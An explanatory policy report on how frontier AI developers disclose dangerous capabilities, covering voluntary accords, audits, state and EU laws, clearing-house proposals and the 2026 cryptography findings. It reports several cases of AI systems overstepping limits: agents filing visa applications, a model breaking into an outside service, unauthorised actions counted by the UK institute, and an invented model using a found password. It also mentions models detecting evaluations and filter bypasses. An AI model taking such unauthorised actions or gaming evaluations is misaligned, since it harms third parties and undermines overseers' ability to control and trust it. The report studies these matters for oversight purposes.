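The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) report the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place for those controls, and the companies "aim" to hold a first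 meeting of the board committee. Stan pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signatory could therefore meet the December requirement for auditors by signing a contract.

In the same statement, officials repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders could not check this assessment without access to the findings.

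Six companies have signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments.

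The most common complaint about the Accord is that nobody can enforce it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Zuckerberg replied that the Accord is a start and "isn't the only thing we will ever do." Its signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Trump said that the authorities, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, would catch people who misuse models, but the complaint is about companies that break their promises.

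*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. The Accord does put a duty on named people within each company, and a board member who has received a bad report can no longer claim ignorance. That could matter in a later lawsuit, even if the promise itself does not.

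### Reporting incidents to the federal task force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. One of its main jobs is to decide how companies should tell the government when a model causes harm. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton described a timely, comprehensive reporting process through which companies and agencies could identify harms and coordinate their responses. The task force is considering making this reporting mandatory.

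Clayton's example was a test at Anthropic. Between May and August 2026, the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He rejected the idea that a developer can blame its model's autonomy when the model hacks a website: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

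These were statements of intent. None of the companies' five December commitments covers incident reports, so a company that finds one of its agents inside someone else's computers still has no federal protocol to follow under the Accord. Officials also learn about a capability from an incident report only after the model has used it, while the June framework is meant to identify the capability before release.

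The task force does not want to depend entirely on what companies choose to send. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested in an October interview that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, and he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as part of that framework. The Accord itself gives officials no right to see an auditor's work, so they would need the company's consent or some other legal power to verify compliance.

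States have moved faster than the federal government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and critical incident reports, with Illinois also requiring safety audits. California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A developer may therefore still have to report to a state even if it treats federal channels as optional.

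### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after the first White House commitments. It was the obvious place for the companies to carry out their pledge to share information on dangerous capabilities with one another. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised to use members' expertise to improve technical evaluations and benchmarks, and to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards.

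The Forum is thus mainly a place to share knowledge. It does not grade members' models, license their release, or fine members that withhold findings. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026.

### Hassabis's proposal and the planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Hassabis published "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", which called for a body that would examine models as well as discuss them. According to TechCentral, developers would fund the body, with backing from the US government. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, and the rest would represent industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers, deception, and risks from acting on their own.

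Under the plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The rules would apply to closed and open models from any country and exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis expected companies to volunteer because being tested would mark a developer as important, which he told Axios was "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige might well attract a company that wants to be seen as a leader, but it gives no reason to report a finding that would delay a launch. The plan relies on its compulsory stage to get those findings reported.

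Altman, Nadella and Musk responded warmly to Hassabis's proposal. Amodei agreed that government should have a role but wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. TechCentral identified China as the clearest gap, because Hassabis did not explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese developers submit their models. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, argues instead that security comes from broad access.

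By September the plan had changed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now intended to create their own body on FINRA's model. Without that oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would keep the voluntary part of Hassabis's design but not the part that would have barred a failing model from the market. Unlike a broker in FINRA, a developer could also leave the authority and stay in business.

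The authority has not launched, so developers can't yet submit models to it, and it has neither published a rating nor disciplined a member. Some websites describe it as already operating, but no credible report supports them. The Straits Times reported that the companies were still exploring the idea when OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. ETV Bharat reported that a launch might come by early 2027, though Hassabis had wanted a body running before the end of 2026.

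### Private evaluators and uninvited ratings

Developers have used private evaluators for outside testing longer than any other channel, mostly on the developers' terms, as with SecureBio's four days with Astra. An evaluator may publish only what its contract allows, and its only sanction is to refuse the work or, if the contract permits, to complain in public.

Giving testers access to a model is also risky, because they must run the dangerous capability to measure it. In the summer of 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, misconfigured an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and accidentally gave the model internet access. The model found a weakness in an outside company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes, according to reporting by The Information that Nolan summarised. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given models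 internet access and switched off some safeguards, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

These episodes strengthen the case for secure, logged testing like that in the August framework. They also show that evaluators need rules about disclosing their own failures, because both the evaluator and the developer that paid for the test have reason to keep accidents quiet.

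Some organisations rate developers without asking. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades based on public documents and a questionnaire, even if they don't answer it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker based on its own safety tests. Such a rater can test any model on sale, so a developer can't prevent an unflattering result by refusing to cooperate.

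An uninvited rater cannot see inside the company. It tests the version of a model that customers get, including the safeguards, and cannot test unreleased models, so it could not have tested Mythos Preview. Its ratings can penalise secrecy by marking a company down for what it has not published, but they are a weak way to find out what the company is hiding.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal for compulsory disclosure is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Training compute is easy to measure, but a developer that trained more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

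According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, all frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They could redact it to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the law. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, while a publisher that hides content from ESRB risks a one-time penalty of about $1 million.

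Under Section 5, the under secretary would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that these bodies would assess whether each very large developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly. This is a harder test than the Accord's, because a licensed verifier would also check whether the company's intended controls are adequate, while the Accord's auditor checks whether they work as intended.

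The verifiers resemble Ball's private certifiers, but according to its sponsors' summary, the bill relies on a legal duty and fines instead of protection from lawsuits. It leaves open whether enough qualified verifiers exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a different plan, which would make federal testing mandatory. It points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and argues that with roughly five frontier developers to examine, the government might do the job faster and more independently.

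The same critique describes a weakness that any compulsory review with a time limit would have. Under the plan it examines, the Commerce Department's testing centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law soon. The House sent it to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, Duball reported. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

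| Channel | Who runs it | What it receives | Who sees the results | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review | NSA and other agencies | The model, for up to 30 days | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | None in the order; officials have used export controls separately |
| Accord audits | Each company, with an auditor it hires | Evidence on whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board | None |
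| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Research and evaluation methods | Members, and partly the public | None |
| Private evaluators | Companies and nonprofits | Access on agreed terms | The developer; others if the contract allows | Refusal to test, or public criticism |
| Uninvited ratings | Advocacy groups and security companies | Public documents and released models | Everyone | Damage to reputation |
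| Standards Authority (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None yet |
| Licensed verifiers (bill) | Private bodies under federal licence | Evidence on each very large developer's safety framework | Federal officials would oversee them | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Capture and antitrust

The companies that disclose have also helped decide how much disclosure the government asks for. An early draft of the June order asked for up to 90 days of access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) summarises Semafor's reporting that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left the White House staff in March, each phoned Trump between the night of 20 May and the following morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies against Chinese rivals. Trump called off the signing hours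 before the ceremony. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks, and the 30 days in the final order were a compromise.

The industry was divided on this. OpenAI supported the original order, and its chief lobbyist broadly favoured working with the government. Still, the episode is good evidence that a few executives can weaken even a voluntary scheme in one night, and developers without such access to the president have to accept the result.

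Smaller developers fear that review will become a badge only large companies can get. Nolan reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework, and that developers of open models worry customers will move to "government-approved" closed ones. Others thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger will depend on whether large customers begin to ask for reviewed models. Hassabis's plan would partly address smaller developers' concerns by exempting start-ups and giving open-source developers representation on the board. An authority run by the three market leaders would have to earn smaller developers' trust without a government supervisor.

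It could also look like a cartel, because competitors that agree on when a model is too dangerous to sell are agreeing to restrict supply, whatever their reasons. Crowell & Moring warned that the Accord's promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared method for testing models should be fairly safe under competition law, but a shared decision to hold models back is much more exposed to legal challenge. After the September meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", which plaintiffs might cite as evidence of coordination.

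The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting at which the companies agreed on their dates. His involvement probably makes an FTC case over the Accord less likely. It does not protect the companies from suits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the three companies' separate authority would have no official present.

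The labs answer that safety needs cooperation. "We all need to work together," Amodei said after the September meeting, "to make sure we can win (the AI race) and win safely." But companies can cooperate on safety without deciding together what to sell, and the antitrust risk would fall if each sent its findings separately to an independent body, as Ball suggests.

Government supervision of that body would also address the missing penalties, but many critics don't trust this government to do it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described the August framework as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. In *Trump just explained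 why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls, and argues that companies already have the internal safety systems that auditors would examine.

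## What must a developer reveal, and who may see it?

Reviewers need much the same information whichever channel a developer uses. They need the model's results in each hazardous field and the level at which the developer would treat a result as dangerous. They also need to know how hard the testers tried, which safeguards the model has and how those have failed, how the company already uses the model, what has gone wrong with it, and what nobody tested. California, New York and the European Union each require part of this, but the two states leave out some of the most useful items, including how hard the testers tried.

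### The contents of a full disclosure

Developers should report capability results separately for each field, because a model can be exceptional at hacking and unremarkable at biology, and a single overall score would hide the difference. Results are also easier to interpret alongside an older model's. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

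The developer also has to state its threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back. Without a threshold, readers can see that a number rose but not whether the rise matters. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always place it a little higher. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it.

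A developer needs to report how many attempts testers allowed during elicitation, with what tools and at what cost. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a program on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300. So a developer could truthfully report failure after ten attempts, while an attacker who made 300 would very probably get in.

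Reviewers need to know how a developer's safeguards have failed as well as how they were designed. News.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after researchers had found a way round the filters. This is a more specific reason for the controls than critics of the administration had offered, and it shows that a single bypass can have serious consequences. Officials lifted the controls at the end of the month.

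Internal use belongs on the list of disclosures because staff often work with a model for weeks before release, so its first accidents are likely to happen on the company's own systems. Incident reports show what a model does in situations nobody designed, which tests can't.

Developers should list what nobody tested, which is the easiest item to forget. If a report doesn't mention chemical weapons, readers can't tell whether the model did badly on the test or was never tested. Developers should also disclose doubts about the tests they did run. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, and News.at reported possible signs of this in up to 43% of automated behaviour checks. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

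Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, proposed a standard template for disclosing a system's risks, the measures against them, formal evaluations and legal compliance, and filled it in for five commercial systems using public information. They did not involve the vendors, partly because a developer writing about itself may omit facts that damage its reputation, but they acknowledged that developers know more about where a system could go wrong.

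### What the law requires

California enacted its law in September 2025, and New York later copied much of the wording. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as the FRONTIER Act does, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.

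Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include in their reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their published safety framework. A small company with a dangerous model could therefore meet the publication rule with little more than a product description. The report doesn't have to state how much computing power the training took, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers.

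| Item | California and New York law | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and the results | The public |
| Thresholds | Large developers describe how they define and assess them | The public |
| Elicitation | No specific requirement | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |
| Safeguards | Large developers describe how they apply and review them; no duty to list known failures | The public |
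| Use inside the company | Large developers summarise their risk assessments, normally every three months | A state office, in confidence |
| Incidents | All frontier developers report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A state office or, in an emergency, another suitable authority; the public gets yearly anonymised figures |
| What nobody tested | No specific requirement | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |

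The laws also define the danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, the last category excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, even though a human attacker with a very capable assistant is one of the main worries about a model like Mythos Preview.

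Incident reports have a similar gap. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists amendments that narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department would probably not have been reportable. Reports of near misses are often the most useful in safety work because they arrive before anyone is hurt, but the bill lets a company keep most near misses to itself.

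New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion, much as under FINRA's "should have concluded" rule. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million, and each later one $3 million.

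New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" every two years in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models' capabilities. Developers pay the running costs of the office that receives it, as industry does for a self-regulatory body, but the office's staff work for the government.

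In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Developers may comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information, seek access to models and order recalls.

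A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a model report for the Commission's AI Office. The report has to explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of the raw evidence as well as the developer's summary. It also covers the versions of the model on offer and how their safeguards differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might help shape expectations worldwide. The European rules go further than the American ones on elicitation, but the public gains less from the difference because the full report goes to officials.

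### Use inside the company

California and New York require summaries of risk from internal use but do not list what a summary should contain. An earlier version of the California bill would have made these assessments public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that summaries cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their proposal covers models that do privileged work for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even when customers can also use them.

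They would give priority to four questions, which they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How far do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones in relevant fields?
- Which safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

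The question about human review matters because a model that helps build its successor could plant flaws in the code or corrupt the training data if it were misaligned or someone had tampered with it.

A report on a released model can miss much of this. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate was for a different internal model from the one behind Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Mowshowitz argued that, given these findings, Anthropic could not confidently say that the model fell short of its threshold for speeding up AI research.

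Charnock and colleagues see drawbacks in disclosure. For example, a company that reveals a large shift of computing power to its own research may push rivals to do the same. They think companies could address most of these drawbacks by publishing summaries and sharing the details only with regulators and trusted evaluators. They suggest a new report at least every 90 days.

They also concede that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the systems it describes, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, since a false report hurts a company only if someone discovers it is false, and internal systems are the part of a developer's work that outsiders see least. Direct access provides stronger evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable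 internal models for the first cross-company assessment of these risks.

### Disclosing the model as well as the product

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Fable is on general sale, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Some business customers can also use Mythos without joining the cybersecurity verification programme, through an Anthropic tool that scans their code for flaws.

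A reviewer who saw only Fable could easily reach the wrong conclusion, because other models answer the requests its filters block. Opus 4.8, an older model, answers blocked hacking requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Someone who asked Fable 5.2 for exploits and graded the replies would be measuring Opus 4.8.

Safeguards can also change much faster than the model's underlying abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, customers have gained convenience without losing safety, but a reviewer who has looked only at the product has to rely on the company to know what the filters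 are holding back. Someone who stole the model's files would not need to get past the filters, because they are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

Reviewers still need to know about each product. Most people can use only Fable, so a disclosure covering only the unfiltered model would exaggerate what the public can do. A full disclosure therefore states what the model can do without safeguards and, for each version, which safeguards apply, who can use it and how well the safeguards have withstood attacks. The EU model report comes closest to this because it describes the model's versions.

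### Who should see which parts

Reviewers need to see working methods for getting past a model's filters, but publishing those methods would be dangerous. Most proposals therefore give full detail to a few recipients and a summary to everyone else. The public would learn that a model has crossed a threshold, in which field, and what the company has done about it. Regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality would also get the test methods, transcripts and known bypasses. People who defend the systems at risk would get whatever they need to fix them, such as the location of a software flaw, but might not need to know much about the model.

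*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers' reports include every dangerous-capability evaluation and its results, who did the testing, current and planned safeguards, incident response plans, and the computing power used for the model. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because thieves could use them to build a competing system.

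Public summaries are more useful when readers can see where the developer has removed something. In California and New York, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who later suspects that the company used a security exemption to hide a bad result can ask for that text.

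As another protection, Kolt and colleagues suggest making some damaging reports anonymous, so that a developer can admit a problem without harming its reputation. This would help in an industry with hundreds of firms, but readers would often guess which AI company had filed a report, because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers and only one or two are likely to have a given ability at any moment.

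### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, based on 66 interviews with experts in government, industry and research, adapts a practice from software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its makers privately and gives them time to repair it before announcing it. In the proposed system, the discovery is an AI model's dangerous ability, and the people who need time are those who would have to defend against it. It has four steps:

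1. A finder discovers the ability. This could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office with legal protection for the people who report to it.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that danger. For hacking, the authors suggest CISA, and for biological weapons the health department.
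4. The lead agency checks the finding and brings in defenders, such as other agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. They prepare before the public learns of the ability.

The paper illustrates this with an invented case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and the company tightens its security. Officials and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

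Project Glasswing resembles this story in some ways, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. But Anthropic chose most of the recipients, and CISA, which would have led the response in the proposed scheme, still had no access two weeks after the announcement. The June 2026 executive order created a clearing house for the software flaws that models find, but not for reports on the models themselves.

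One paper estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports on about $8 million a year. Getting the reports is harder. People keep quiet for several reasons, including fear of leaks, the lack of an obvious office to tell, and the risk that checking whether a model knows nuclear secrets could itself be a crime. The paper recommends stronger mandatory reporting, with penalties for inaccurate reports and some way to verify them.

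Defenders also benefit only if hostile actors either don't yet know the ability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. Hostile actors could get an openly released model from its first day, so defenders would then depend on the ability staying secret. Defences in biology can take far longer than a software repair, so the secrecy would have to last longer.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

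In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed three sets of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. They handled each set differently.

On 28 July Anthropic publicly announced that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist future quantum computers. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day from the competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards. Publishing the weakness openly did little harm because HAWK was still only a candidate in that competition.

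Anthropic consulted outside cryptographers before publishing the second set, four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It shared the papers with them on 16 November and released them on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found no practical break of standards in use.

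The third set is still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The findings did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

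Judged by the clearing-house proposal, the first step went well because both companies reported the discovery, although state rules probably didn't require them to describe it. They didn't have to publish a report because the models were unreleased, and they probably had no duty to report an incident because no harm had resulted. Their confidential summaries of internal risk might have mentioned the findings, depending on how each company assessed them. Both companies said they had reported "promptly" but withheld the dates needed to check this.

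Keeping the discovery quiet went much worse. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* recounts the events. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic bombshells, and rumours spread for days, mixing the secret findings with the forthcoming lattice papers. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's work, posted a digital fingerprint of a paper's title. Others worked out the title by the next morning. A fingerprint is hard to reverse when the text is long, but a title is short enough to guess. Hoskinson had not mixed in random characters first, so people could guess titles and compare fingerprints until one matched.

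US agencies warned on 2 December that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use, but they did not name it, which left room for more guessing. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while officials also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

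Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but said he could not give details. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that when pressed on X about what was affected, Prince replied that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from a widely used elliptic curve. These statements did not reveal a method of attack, but anyone watching which systems the defenders replaced could narrow the search for one.

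Coordinated disclosure works less well for a weakness in the underlying mathematics than for a software bug. A company can fix a bug and send the fix to its users with little explanation. A mathematical weakness can't be fixed that way, so every organisation that relies on the method has to replace it, and officials can't ask them all to do so without revealing that something is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organisations have fewer specialists and know less about the reason for hurrying. A vague warning makes it easier for them to ask for a delay. Gongora, who works on encryption at De Montfort University, has found that organisations accept the threat is real and then ask whether the change could wait a few more years.

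The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement announced no suspension. It cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy delays only those who would not have found the weakness themselves, and pausing the research would stop only the defenders.

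The argument is especially strong in mathematics, where a rival needs a capable model and no rare materials. It is a good reason to keep searching and to warn people early, but it doesn't show that the companies should publish their methods now. Publishing would give every attacker the result at once, including those who would have needed years to reach it. The stronger objection to the companies' secrecy is that independent cryptographers can't check the findings the way they checked the lattice papers. As a partial remedy, Eurasia Review's essay suggests that independent reviewers issue short, dated statements separating what they know, what must stay confidential and what people should do. Reviewers with access to the secret findings could do this without revealing a method.

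### A worked submission

The submission below is for an invented model, Tern-2, from an invented company with revenue above $500 million. It is the version a confidential reviewer would see.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Versions | One model, two products. Tern-2 Chat is on general sale with all filters on. Tern-2 Lab has the hacking filter off and goes to 40 vetted customers. |
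| Hacking | We tested the model without filters on 200 known software flaws. With debugging tools and up to 100 attempts per flaw, it wrote a working attack for 62 (31%). With no tools and one attempt, it managed 9 (4.5%). Our threshold, fixed before testing, is 25% under the stronger conditions. The model exceeds it. |
| Biology | On 90 laboratory troubleshooting questions, the model matched the median of 12 specialists. Our threshold is the score of the best specialist, and the model did not reach it. |
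| Safeguards and failures | In 60 hours, outside testers got past the hacking filter in two ways. We have closed one. The other still works about once in 50 tries. |
| Use inside the company | About 300 staff have used the unfiltered model since 4 May. It writes code for our training systems, and a person reviews roughly two-thirds of its changes. |
| Incidents | On 19 June the model used a password it had found to open a server outside its task. We noticed after nine hours and know of no harm. |
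| Not tested | Chemical weapons, attacks on industrial equipment, any language but English. We ran no laboratory trial with novices. The model voiced suspicion of being tested in 12% of runs. |

An evasive company could replace the hacking entry with this: "In standardised testing, Tern-2 produced working attacks for fewer than 5% of software flaws, well below our 25% threshold. Tern-2 Chat also blocks requests for help with cyberattacks."

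Each figure in the evasive entry is accurate, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. The company compared a score from the weaker test with a threshold meant for the stronger one. It also left out the number of attempts, the unfiltered product and the bypass that still works. The entry might pass as a summary of results in California and New York, since neither state specifically requires a developer to describe elicitation. However, both states also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

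The company could still keep some of the candid entry from the public. It might disclose that Tern-2 exceeds the hacking threshold, that 40 vetted customers have an unfiltered version, and that it is withholding the details of one unrepaired bypass for security reasons. Attackers would learn that a bypass exists, which is a real drawback, but they would probably have assumed so already.

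## How can reviewers tell whether a disclosure is complete?

A reviewer can show that a disclosure is incomplete by finding something the developer left out, but nobody can show that it is complete, because no set of tests covers everything a model might do and outsiders never see all of a company's records. Reviewers can only look where omissions are most likely and report how thoroughly they searched. They usually settle which models to cover, agree on access, run tests, compare the results with the developer's, resolve disagreements and write a report.

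### Deciding which models qualify

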